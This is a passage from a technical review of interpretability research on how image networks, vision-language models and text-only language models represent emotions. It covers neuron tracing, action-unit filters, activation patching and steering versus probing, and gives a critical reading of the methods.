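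Claims about groups of features are safer than claims about individual ones. Shu and colleagues did not retrain their autoencoders with new seeds, but the broad contrast between concentrated fear and diffuse disgust held across seven models, each with its own autoencoders, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The average of 3.3 features per layer is less certain, because most of the autoencoders had about 16,000 features and wider ones might split the same emotions further. The division of joy into social and achievement kinds is even less certain, because it appeared in only some models and depended on the researchers' reading of examples. Researchers could test it by training several autoencoders on one model and checking whether the same texts end up in each group.

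A steering result doesn't depend on another run finding the same feature. Adding the direction that Du and colleagues identified raises the pitch of the voice, whether or not a different seed would have produced that direction. But this shows only that the direction can change the speech. The system may normally use other directions to produce an angry voice.

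## Tracing emotion up through the layers of an image network

Learned features describe what a layer represents, but not how earlier layers produced it. Researchers can study this in an image network by tracing an emotion unit's incoming weights back to the facial parts, shapes and edges that feed it. No published study appears to have done this for any of CLIP's emotion neurons. The best evidence comes from smaller, image-only networks, so it also shows what a network can learn about emotion without language.

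### Reading the weights between two layers

A neuron's activation depends on the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k x_k$ of the activations $x_k$ in the layer below. A unit with a positive weight $w_k$ excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. In a convolutional layer, each weight also applies to a particular position in the neuron's receptive field. A face detector might have positive weights for eye detectors in the upper part of that field and for mouth detectors in the lower part.

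To trace a neuron, researchers list its largest incoming weights, visualize the units those weights come from, and use labelled images to check what these units detect. They repeat this for each unit until they reach lines and colours. Chris Olah and his co-workers developed the approach on InceptionV1. In that network, contrast detectors combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).

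How much an input contributes to a neuron depends on its activation as well as its weight. Suppose a happiness neuron has a weight of 0.8 for raised mouth corners and 0.3 for shirt collars, and a formal portrait activates the mouth unit at 2 and the collar unit at 5. The mouth unit then contributes 1.6 and the collar unit 1.5, despite the collar's much smaller weight. Researchers therefore need to look at the products of weight and activation, $w_k x_k$, on real images as well as the weights.

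Tracing a neuron back one layer may also reveal little about the simpler features it is built from. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names neurons automatically, examined the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In its examples, the three neurons with the largest weights into a class already seemed to detect that class. Among the 50,000 largest weights, weight size had a correlation of 0.26 with how similar the neuron and class were in meaning. The neurons one layer below a happiness neuron may likewise be less selective happiness detectors, so researchers might have to go back several layers to find neurons that detect mouths and eyes.

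### Action units in networks trained on expressions

If a network builds expressions from facial parts, some of its neurons should respond to action units, the coded movements of facial muscles. Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, looked for such neurons in a small network whose only training labels were emotions. It had three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by a layer of 300 units and the output. (A filter is one set of weights applied at every position in the image.)

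The researchers trained it separately on two collections of greyscale faces. They took 1,308 frames from 327 short sequences in the CK+ dataset and 4,178 labelled images from the Toronto Face Dataset. Each CK+ sequence runs from a neutral face to a full expression. The network reached 95.1% accuracy on the eight CK+ categories and 88.6% on the seven Toronto ones.

Khorrami and colleagues selected ten of the 256 filters in the third layer and found the ten training images that activated each one most. They traced these activations back through the network to show which parts of the face caused them. Several filters appeared to respond to the pulled lip corners of a smile, a wrinkled nose or a stretched mouth.

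CK+ also has labels for action units, which the network had not seen, so the researchers could check these impressions. For each filter and action unit, they made one histogram $Q$ of the filter's maximum activations on faces with the action unit and another, $R$, for faces without it. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q \,\|\, R) = \sum_b Q(b)\,\log\frac{Q(b)}{R(b)}$$

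where $b$ runs over the bins of the histogram. The action unit with the largest divergence became the filter's best match. Three of the ten filters matched action unit 12, which pulls the lip corners, and the other seven each matched a different one, such as the nose wrinkler or the inner brow raiser. In most cases the match agreed with the visualization.

This is good evidence that some filters respond to particular parts of an expression, but the measure doesn't show whether an action unit excites a filter or inhibits it. If a filter is strongly active on 80% of faces with an action unit and 20% of faces without it, the divergence is 0.83 using natural logarithms, and swapping the percentages gives the same value. The top images help show which it is for the ten selected filters, but the other 246 have no such check.

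A filter that matches an action unit may also detect something that accompanies it. People often show their teeth when they smile, as Khorrami and colleagues point out, so a "lip corner" filter could be a teeth detector. It could also respond to particular people's faces. The CK+ images include the last three frames of each sequence, which are nearly alike, so a filter's top ten images could come from as few as four sequences. Pose could also affect the response, because a tilted head can change the apparent shape of the brows and mouth. The researchers did not test for identity or pose.

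Both possibilities are plausible, given results from other networks. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that a network trained to recognise expressions also learned to represent identity. The same study tested pose by training a simple classifier to name expressions from two views of a face, then testing it on a third. The classifier was 53.4% accurate using the network's final features and 20.4% accurate using the raw pixels. The network had therefore learned something about expressions that holds across viewpoints, although this doesn't show that any particular filter responds consistently across them.

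A more direct test is to change one action unit and keep the rest of the face the same. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* did this for networks trained on face databases from two countries. In both, the output unit for "happy" responded more strongly as the lip corners rose. Stretching the mouth open lowered the response, but the pattern differed between the databases. Each network also classified faces from the other database poorly. The features a network uses to recognize "happy" therefore depend partly on which people's faces it was trained on.

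A network can recognise an expression without concentrating on the action units that define it. *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues* (Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues, 2024) used a codebook and facial landmarks to map where the action units for each labelled expression should appear, then compared these maps with the average activity in a late layer of each of 11 classifiers. On the RAF-DB dataset, the cosine similarities ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. The most accurate classifier, a transformer called APViT, had the lowest similarity. Adding a training term that rewarded similarity to the maps raised APViT's similarity to 0.85 but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 91.00% to 91.03%.

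These results are compatible with Khorrami's, because a layer's average activity can spread over the whole face even if a few of its filters track the mouth corners. But we can't generalise from ten selected filters to the whole network, and APViT's results show that a network can reach the same accuracy with quite different internal attention.

Newer studies mostly give the network information about action units during training. *MER-CLIP* (2025) uses descriptions of action units to train a network on micro-expressions, which are very brief facial movements. Its heatmaps then concentrate on areas such as the mouth corners. *AULLM++* (2026) trains a model to detect the action units themselves. Its middle layers capture small changes in texture, and its later layers combine them into regions around the relevant muscles. These studies show that a network can learn action units when it is trained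 with information about them, but whether vision transformers learn them without it seems to be untested.

### Expression units without expression training

CLIP wasn't trained on a set of expression labels, so networks trained for other purposes are a closer comparison than expression classifiers. In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied three networks with almost identical architectures. One had learned to identify 2,622 people, another to recognise objects, and the third was untrained, with random weights.

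They showed each network 624 faces, from 104 people making six expressions each. In the last convolutional layer, they looked for units whose responses varied significantly with expression ($P \le 0.01$) but not with identity ($P > 0.01$). This rule addresses the identity problem in the earlier work. They then trained a classifier on the selected units' responses and tested it on 4,800 real-world faces, where guessing would give 16.7% accuracy.

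| Network | Selected units (of 100,352) | Accuracy on real-world faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on identity | 1,259 (1.25%) | 29.6% |
| Trained on objects | 835 (0.83%) | 23.3% |
| Untrained | 644 (0.64%) | 21.6% |

The numbers of units are weak evidence on their own, because with a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of units would pass the expression test by chance even if none responded to expression. The identity test would then remove some of them. Accuracy on new faces is more informative. When Zhou and colleagues turned the faces upside down, scrambled them or reversed their contrast, accuracy fell close to chance for all three networks, so simple properties such as texture are unlikely to explain the results.

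Training on identity made the largest difference. Human participants scored 46.8% on the same faces, and only the identity-trained network made mistakes that resembled theirs. When one expression was gradually blended into another, this network also switched categories fairly sharply, as people do, while the other two networks' responses changed more evenly.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that some units in networks with random weights prefer faces to other images. The share of these units rose from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.579% in the fifth. Selectivity can therefore increase with depth because of the architecture, before any training, so measurements of selectivity in trained networks need an untrained baseline.

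### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures in a network for objects

Photographs can also be emotional without showing an expression, as a picture of a wound is. In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) built a network called EmoNet to recognise such emotional content. They started from AlexNet, a network that recognises objects (University of Colorado Boulder, *computer system knows how you feel*, 2019). EmoNet sorted images into 11 emotion categories, and tests on more than 25,000 images and film clips showed that image content was enough to predict the category and valence of people's ratings.

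Unlike EmoNet, which was trained on emotions, VGG-16 was trained only to recognise objects. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) tested whether single neurons in VGG-16 distinguish emotional pictures. They used the International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS), which include ratings of how pleasant people find each image. After removing ambiguous cases, they sorted the remaining 1,027 IAPS and 1,110 NAPS images into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and converted them to greyscale.

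The researchers treated each filter as a neuron and averaged its response over the whole image. For each emotion category $e$, they calculated

$$d'_e = \frac{\bar X_e - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar X_{e'} + \bar X_{e''})}{s}$$

where $\bar X_e$ is the neuron's mean response to that category, the other two means belong to the remaining categories, and $s$ measures the spread of the responses. The category with the largest value is the neuron's preferred one. Liu and colleagues discarded the 20% of neurons with the weakest preferences and kept those that preferred the same category in both image sets. The result is a set of emotion-sensitive neurons, meaning neurons that a statistical score picks because they respond more to one emotion than to others.

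The researchers found emotion-sensitive neurons in all 13 convolutional layers, but some would qualify by chance because every neuron has some preferred category. If preferences in the two image sets were independent and evenly divided, about 21% of neurons would qualify this way (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 3). The better evidence is that more neurons qualified than the researchers expected from random overlap, especially in deeper layers, where preferences were also stronger. In a VGG-16 with random weights, selectivity was generally low and didn't clearly increase with depth. The trained network had more emotion-sensitive neurons than the random one mainly from the fifth layer onward, so training on objects seems to matter most there.

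To test whether the neurons affect recognition, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output layer with one that made a yes-or-no decision, such as "unpleasant" or "not unpleasant", and trained only that layer. Then, one layer at a time, they either multiplied the selected neurons' output by up to six or deactivated the neurons. The table gives the F1 score for the layer with the largest effect and, where they amplified the neurons, for the best multiplier.

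| Image set and emotion | Intact | Gain raised | Deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, pleasant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| IAPS, neutral | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| IAPS, unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| NAPS, pleasant | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| NAPS, neutral | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| NAPS, unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Deactivating the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on recognition, and raising their gain either helped slightly or made it worse. The improvements from raising the gain of the selected neurons are small, and picking the best of many layers and multipliers probably exaggerates them. The drops in recognition from deactivating the selected neurons are too large to be explained this way.

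The rest of the layer may still contain information about emotion despite the large drop in score. About a third of the IAPS images are unpleasant, so a coin flip would score roughly 0.40 on a test set with the same mix. A score of 0.13 suggests that the damaged network labels nearly every image "not unpleasant". The output layer had learned to rely on these neurons, so removing them may mainly bias its answers. Retraining the output layer with these neurons deactivated would show how much information about emotion remains.

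The neurons may also be detecting something other than emotion. Converting the images to greyscale rules out colour, and Liu and colleagues could not predict the emotion category from a standard summary of the images' low-level features. Objects are a more serious concern. If unpleasant pictures often show snakes and pleasant ones often show puppies, a snake detector will look like a neuron for unpleasantness. Requiring the same preference in both image sets doesn't rule this out if both contain the same kinds of objects.

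The researchers sorted the images by object and found that neurons responded more strongly to emotion categories than to object categories. But in deeper layers, the effect of emotion depended on the object. The researchers call the analysis preliminary because some object groups were so small. They also couldn't easily separate emotion from the presence of faces or living things.

A larger dataset, *EmoSet* (Yang, 2023), could help. It has 118,000 annotated images in eight emotion categories, with labels for brightness, colourfulness, scene, object, facial expression and human action. Researchers could compare a neuron's responses to pleasant and unpleasant pictures of dogs in similar light. If the responses no longer differ, the neuron was probably responding to the objects or the light. If they still differ for dogs, streets and faces alike, the case that the neuron tracks something about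 emotion would be much stronger.

### The missing trace of CLIP's emotion neurons

Two papers trace other concepts through image networks, but neither traces an emotion neuron. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used an approximate form of activation patching to find the image neurons in CLIP that matter most for an object class, and compared the resulting circuits across image styles. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) describes a general method for image networks that groups image regions into concepts and estimates how much each contributes to concepts in later layers.

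*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closest to what such a trace would need. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, and connects the learned features of neighbouring layers. The importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later one $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

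where $m$ is the output under study and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. Suppose a mouth-corner feature is 2 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a smile feature, and each unit of the smile feature adds 3 to the output. The importance of the connection is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The method starts in the last layer, keeps the most important features, and works backwards to the features that feed them.

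A published circuit for a tabby cat, from a transformer trained on ImageNet classes, shows what tracing a face could look like. The early and middle layers contain features for fur and whiskers. Features for whiskers and an eye in layer 8 contribute to a cat's-face feature in layer 9, which then combines with features for stripes and fur. The published circuits in CLIP cover curves, positions in the image, and objects such as telephones and clocks.

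*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also measured how much of a class score its circuits preserve when everything else is set to typical values. In CLIP, averaged over circuits of different sizes, circuits preserved 82% of the score with learned features, compared with 27% with random ones and 32% with neurons. This suggests that tracing single neurons would work poorly in transformer versions of CLIP, although it may work better in RN50x4, where neurons are easier to interpret.

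The output $m$ can be the activation of any feature, not just a class score. The study traced its curve detectors this way, and researchers could do the same for a smile feature in CLIP's image network. However, the method averages each feature over all positions in the image, so it could lose the arrangement of eyes and mouth that makes a face. It also shows only indirectly how attention affects features.

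Researchers could trace the happiness neuron in RN50x4 by reading the weights directly, but the architecture makes this laborious. RN50x4 is a residual network, in which each block adds its output to what earlier blocks produced. A neuron near the end can therefore receive contributions from several blocks, and a trace through only the last one would miss the rest. The network also rescales its units between layers, so researchers have to include that scaling in the weights before comparing them.

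The researchers would need separate traces for photographs, drawings and printed words, because these probably reach the neuron by different routes. A trace averaged over all three might list units that detect mouths and units that detect letters without showing which are which. For the photographs, they could test the contributing units on faces with action-unit labels, using several people who each show several expressions from different angles. This should make it easy to tell units that respond to identity or pose from units that respond to the mouth.

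The trace would also have to predict what happens when units are deactivated. Deactivating the detectors for raised mouth corners should lower the happiness neuron's response to photographs of smiles but leave its response to the printed word "joy" mostly unchanged. Deactivating the letter detectors should mainly lower the response to the word. If each intervention lowered both responses, the two routes would share more than is apparent from the weights, or the units would be polysemantic.

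Such a trace could also uncover features that have little to do with emotion. In the ImageNet transformer, the circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy barely changed. A similar edit could show whether CLIP's happiness neuron depends on party decorations as well as smiles.

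## Tracing emotion from image to sentence in a vision-language model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the layers, attention heads and neurons through which an emotional picture changes the text that Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, writes. They traced emotion from the point where the image tokens enter the language model, so their work doesn't cover how the image encoder recognises a smile.

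The model received a picture and an unemotional text, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and had to continue the text with emotion. It wrote about relief and gratitude when given a happy picture, and about loneliness when given a sad one. The text was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the picture.

### From pairs of pictures to an emotion vector

Zhang and colleagues collected pictures of people, animals, anime characters and emojis from the web, each with one clear emotion and no writing. They kept only pictures whose emotion Qwen3-VL-4B itself recognised with high confidence. They then used Google's image generator, Nano Banana, to make a neutral copy of each one. They told it to close the mouth, smooth the forehead and remove any tears, but leave the person's identity and the background alone.

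The researchers ran the model on both pictures with the same text and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start writing. If $h^{+}_{i,l}$ is the vector at layer $l$ for the emotional picture in pair $i$, and $h^{-}_{i,l}$ is the vector for its neutral copy, the emotion vector is the average difference:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\big(h^{+}_{i,l} - h^{-}_{i,l}\big)$$

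The set $U$ contains only pairs in which the emotional picture led the model to write with the right emotion. To check this, the researchers had a second model list words for the emotional tone of the text, then looked these words up on several emotion wheels. The hit rate is the share of wheels on which the words match the picture's label. They used 250 pairs to calculate vectors for anger, fear, happiness and sadness, and another 250 for the experiments that follow.

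The researchers then added each vector to the residual stream, one layer at a time, while the model continued a text about a neutral picture. Adding vectors in the early layers had little effect. The effect was largest in layers 16 to 22 and peaked at layer 19, where the anger vector raised the hit rate by about 40% relative to its starting value. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, so the peak is just past the middle. When they converted the layer-19 anger vector directly into word scores, the high-scoring words included "aggressive".

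### Scoring heads and neurons

The usual measure for activation patching, the model's preference for one answer over another, doesn't work well here, because a story can be sad without containing any particular word. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how far a head restores the direction of the emotion vector. They kept the same fraction but replaced the preference with $I$, the cosine similarity between the attention output at layer $l$ and the emotion vector $S_l$. When they patched one earlier head $H$, its score was

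$$R(H) = \frac{I_{\text{patched}} - I_{\text{neutral}}}{I_{\text{emotional}} - I_{\text{neutral}}}$$

For example, if the similarity is 0.1 for the neutral picture, 0.6 for the emotional one and 0.35 after patching, the head restores half of the difference.

A head can score well on this measure without contributing to the emotion, because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the emotion vector points along the first axis and the attention output is (1, 3), which gives a similarity of 0.32. If patching a head reduces the second number to 1, the similarity rises to 0.71, although the first number hasn't changed. Such a head makes the emotion more prominent by removing other content.

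There are far more neurons than heads, so patching them one by one would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron from a gradient. For neuron $u$, the score is

$$G(u) = \big(a_u^{+} - a_u^{-}\big)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_u^{-}}$$

where $a_u^{+}$ and $a_u^{-}$ are its activations for the emotional and neutral pictures. If a neuron's activation is 3 for an angry face and 1 for the neutral copy, and each extra unit would raise the restoration score by 0.04, its estimated contribution is 0.08. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which may not hold for large changes.

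The researchers started from the best-scoring heads, found the token that mattered most to each head, and calculated the gradient through that token's key. A token's key helps determine how much attention it receives, while its value determines what the head copies from it. The method therefore finds neurons that influence which tokens a head attends to, but it could miss neurons that supply the emotional content the head copies.

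### Three stages between the picture and the text

Zhang and colleagues divided the prompt into image tokens, query tokens (the text except its last token) and the last token. They used gradients to estimate how much information moved between these groups in each layer, then tested the estimates by patching each group in three ranges of layers.

| Stage | Layers | Tokens with the largest effect | Gain in hit rate from patching them |
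|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 0–7 | Image | +15.0% |
| Aggregation | 8–18 | Query | +16.2% |
| Execution | 19–35 | Last | +17.3% |

The researchers think the first stage converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. In the second stage, the query tokens collect emotional information from the image. In the third, the last token takes this information mainly from the query tokens, and the model uses it to generate text. The last token also attends directly to the image between layers 14 and 21.

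The first and last rows of the table would look much the same for almost any task. The two runs have identical text, so they initially differ only in the image tokens, and copying those tokens in the earliest layers should transfer nearly all of the difference. The model calculates its next word from the last token, so copying that token in a late layer transfers the answer too. The middle row is more informative, because the last token could have gotten its information directly from the image tokens instead of through the query tokens.

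Other vision-language models seem to use the query tokens in the same way for tasks unrelated to emotion. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked four LLaVA models questions such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. They blocked attention between groups of tokens, nine layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

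In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking the question's access to the image in the first few layers lowered this probability by about 60%. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six types of question. Blocking the last token's access to the question in the middle layers also lowered the probability, but blocking that token's access to the image had little effect. These models therefore probably use the route through the query tokens to answer questions about pictures in general. If any part of that route is specific to emotion, it would be the heads and neurons.

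*What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked the query tokens from attending to the image, and the model failed completely at describing it, even though the words it was generating could still attend to the image. When the study blocked only the generated words, the descriptions still reached an F1 score of 0.4. The query tokens evidently hold a summary of the whole image.

Later layers can still use the image tokens, at least when researchers alter them. Xing and colleagues changed how the larger Qwen3-VL-8B interpreted faces by adding emotion vectors at the image tokens about two-thirds of the way through the network.

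Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the three stages apply to a less basic emotion by counting how often the model wrote "hopeful" after each kind of patch. Patching the image tokens had the largest effect in the early layers (a frequency of 0.036), the query tokens in the middle layers (0.027) and the last token in the late layers (0.036). The middle stage is the least certain, because patching the last token there gave 0.024, almost as much as the query tokens. Patching the query tokens also had a larger effect in the late layers (0.032) than in the middle.

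### Separate heads for each emotion, then common ones

The researchers scored the heads against the emotion vectors at layers 19 and 35. Few heads restored the layer-19 vector for all four emotions, though some did so for sadness, anger and fear but not happiness. The heads that restored the layer-35 vector were much more often shared by all four. The model may therefore use partly separate heads to identify the emotion a picture conveys and then shared heads to express it.

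The late heads contribute to several emotions, which is one test of a reusable part, but they may not represent anything emotional. A head that passes on whatever the query tokens contain would help with every emotion, and probably with unrelated questions such as what a door is made of. The middle heads shared by sadness, anger and fear are better candidates for reusable parts of emotion concepts, because they might carry something like unpleasantness. Researchers could test this by checking whether these heads also respond to unpleasant pictures that show none of these emotions, such as a photograph of rotting food.

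The neurons seem to follow a similar progression. When Zhang and colleagues traced neurons for anger, they found that those in the middle layers were associated with words such as "killing", and those in the late layers with "angry". They conclude that the model first represents what could cause an emotion and then the emotion itself. This is plausible, but their published examples concern only anger. A neuron for killing might also respond just as strongly to a calm scene from a war museum.

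The researchers disabled the anger heads while the model processed angry pictures. The text became much less angry, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. Restoring the anger heads' activations during the neutral run brought much of the anger back. This is good evidence that the heads affect how the model expresses anger on this task.

### What happens when researchers amplify the parts

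If these heads and neurons carry emotional information, amplifying them should help the model recognise emotions. Zhang and colleagues doubled the chosen heads' attention scores for the image and multiplied the chosen neurons' activations by 1.5. They tested the model on nine datasets from MER-UniBench, a benchmark of emotional video clips, using one frame from each clip. The average score rose from 58.1% to 64.8%.

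Comparisons with random parts are available for three of the datasets. Each dataset has its own accuracy measure, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| What the researchers amplified | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.92 | 51.65 | 40.42 |
| Chosen heads | 59.12 | 55.86 | 47.42 |
| Random heads | 56.35 | 53.77 | 41.93 |
| Chosen neurons | 59.12 | 53.89 | 45.76 |
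| Random neurons | 54.99 | 49.81 | 41.11 |
| Chosen heads and neurons | 66.03 | 54.97 | 49.67 |

On MER2023, the chosen heads raised the score by 5.2 points and random heads raised it by 2.4, nearly half as much. Random heads produced about half the chosen heads' gain on CMU-MOSI and a fifth on OV-MERD+. Much of the benefit on the first two datasets therefore comes from increasing the model's attention to the image, whichever heads are used. Consistent with this, PAI, an earlier method that increases attention to images without targeting emotion, scored 59.61 on MER2023, slightly more than the chosen heads.

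The evidence for the neurons is better, because amplifying random neurons produced only about a fifth of the chosen neurons' gain on MER2023 and made the model worse on CMU-MOSI. But the result depends on how many neurons are amplified. Amplifying the top ten for each head instead of the top 30 gave a MER2023 score of 53.14, slightly below the unmodified model's.

The neurons also helped less in other models. Amplifying both heads and neurons raised the average by 2.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.7 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, but amplifying neurons alone raised it by only 0.6 and 0.7. The combined intervention seems to transfer across models, but the evidence for emotion neurons comes mostly from the original 4B model.

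Stronger emotional signals could make the model report emotion where there is none. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking it to name the emotion in neutral pictures. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.6%. The model's descriptions of neutral pictures also became slightly more emotional, rising from 1.43 to 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Circular scoring and edited pictures

The head scores are partly circular. Zhang and colleagues define an emotion vector as the difference between two sets of activations, then look for heads that restore that difference. If the vector also contains something other than emotion, heads that carry that other information will score well too. Using separate pairs for the vectors and the analysis prevents the researchers from selecting heads that fit the quirks of particular pictures, but they could still select heads that respond to a quirk shared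 by all the pairs.

The editing could easily introduce such a quirk, because only the neutral picture in each pair comes from the image generator. If the generator leaves a slight trace, such as smoother skin, the model may detect it, and the trace would then be part of the vector for every emotion. It could even make some attention heads appear to handle emotion in general.

The instructions also required the generator to remove speech bubbles and objects that mainly convey emotion, including party hats and threatening weapons. A happiness vector may therefore partly represent parties, and an anger vector may partly represent weapons. Similarly, the neurons associated with "killing" might detect a gun that is missing from the neutral copy.

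The researchers checked how closely the two pictures in each pair matched. The image encoders' vectors for the two pictures had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and the vision-language models judged the main objects, the background and the person's identity to be the same at least 96% of the time. These checks rule out large changes but not small ones, because the emotion itself accounts for only a small part of the vector and a trace of editing could be just as small.

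A better control would use the generator to make both pictures. It could produce an angry version and a sad version of one neutral photograph, with the same background and no added objects. Any general trace of editing would then appear in both and cancel out in the subtraction.

The tests on the model's text are less circular than the head scores because they measure the emotion in what the model writes, not similarity to the vector. But the experiments with disabled and restored heads used the same kind of edited pairs. The benchmark is the most independent test because it used ordinary video frames, but random heads did surprisingly well on it.

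### Where emotion is readable and where steering works

Layer 19 is central to the three-stage account partly because adding an emotion vector has the largest effect there. That doesn't establish that the emotion forms at layer 19, because the layer where adding the vector works best may not be the one where the model represents the emotion most clearly.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering in three omni-modal models, which accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 examples of five emotions, divided equally among the three input types. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the emotion in sound or images, then tested it on text. They also steered one layer at a time while the model answered neutral prompts, and used a separate classifier to judge how emotional the answers were. They generated 16,800 answers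 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B alone.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer where the probe works best | Layer where steering works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best layer for reading emotion ranged from early in the network to the end, but the best layer for steering was always between about 48% and 74% of the way through. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the average probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector.

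Their headline 26-fold difference exaggerates the gap because it compares layer 27 with four layers steered together (10, 14, 18 and 22), which raised the probability by 0.55. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, so the difference between single layers is about sevenfold. That ratio is also imprecise because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero.

The researchers decided in advance to count either of two results as a separation between reading and steering. The first was a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across the layers. None of the models met this criterion, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.55. The second was a distance of at least five layers between the peak in probe accuracy and the peak in steering effect. All three models met it, with distances of 7, 10 and 9 layers.

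The distance between peaks can be misleading when a curve is nearly flat. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. Emotion is thus almost as readable at layer 20 as at layer 27, but it remains readable in later layers where steering no longer works. MiniCPM-o is a weaker case because steering it toward joy at four layers together had no clear effect, so the position of its steering peak may not mean much.

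Wang, Dang and colleagues explain the late failure by when emotion words become likely outputs. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23. By layer 27, the next word is mostly determined, and few calculations remain for an added vector to influence. A probe can still detect the emotion there because the residual stream still carries it.

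So the peak at layer 19 in Qwen3-VL-4B doesn't show where an emotion forms. It may reflect where steering works in general, since layer 19 is 54% of the way through the network, within the range where steering worked best in the other three models. Researchers could test this by adding a vector for something unemotional, such as formal language, and checking whether its effect also peaks near layer 19.

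Patching gives better evidence about where information moves, because it uses activations the model itself produces. But it can show that a layer carries emotional information without showing that the layer created it. To establish where an emotion forms, researchers would need to find a layer whose inputs contain only simpler cues and whose output contains the emotion, then show that disabling the layer's calculation removes the emotion.

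### Emotion circuits in text-only models

Text-only language models are easier to study because researchers can change the emotion without editing pictures. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events, such as handing in a report, with good, neutral and bad outcomes. They told Llama-3.2-3B to reply to each one with a particular emotion and calculated emotion vectors from the model's activations.

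They scored each neuron by how strongly it pushes the residual stream toward the emotion vector. If neuron $j$ has activation $g_j$ and output weights $w_j$, its contribution to emotion vector $v_e$ is

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

Each attention head's score was how far the activations moved away from the emotion's vector when that head was set to zero. The highest-scoring neurons and heads from all layers formed a circuit for each emotion. Adding an emotion's typical activations to its circuit, without any instruction, produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies to new events, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering with emotion vectors.

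The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). Zhang and colleagues also found shared heads in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. In both models, emotions may differ more in what the neurons write into the residual stream than in which heads move that information between tokens.

When the researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence for the heads was again weaker than the evidence for the neurons. Disabling one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129, more than disabling the best-scoring head did for five of the six emotions. Disabling eight chosen heads per layer lowered the score by 434 to 562, compared with 323 for eight random ones. Disabling 128 chosen neurons per layer lowered it by at least 549, compared with 10 for random ones.

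These neuron results are circular in the same way as the restoration scores. The researchers chose neurons because they push activations toward the emotion vector, then measured how far the activations moved along it, so a large drop is to be expected. The replies are a better test, and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on it than Llama. Even with twice the amplification, its replies had the intended emotion only 66.18% of the time, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. The researchers suggest that safety training makes this model resist some negative emotions.

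### Judgements about a situation as parts of an emotion

A circuit for anger can show which neurons produce it without showing which simpler ideas make it up. Appraisal theory, from psychology, suggests candidates for these ideas. It holds that emotions arise from judgements about a situation, called appraisals, such as whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. An unpleasant event tends to make people feel angry if they blame someone else and guilty if they blame themselves.

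Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for such judgements in language models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), using 6,800 descriptions of emotional experiences whose writers had named their own emotion and rated the situation on 23 appraisals. In ten models, probes for emotion improved until about the middle layers and changed little afterwards. Patching the outputs of attention or neuron layers could transfer an emotion from one text to another, but only in a band of mostly middle layers.

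The researchers then trained a linear model to predict each appraisal rating from the activations. Its weights gave a vector $v_a$ for appraisal $a$. Because appraisals often go together, they removed any part of the vector that the other appraisals could account for:

$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a$$

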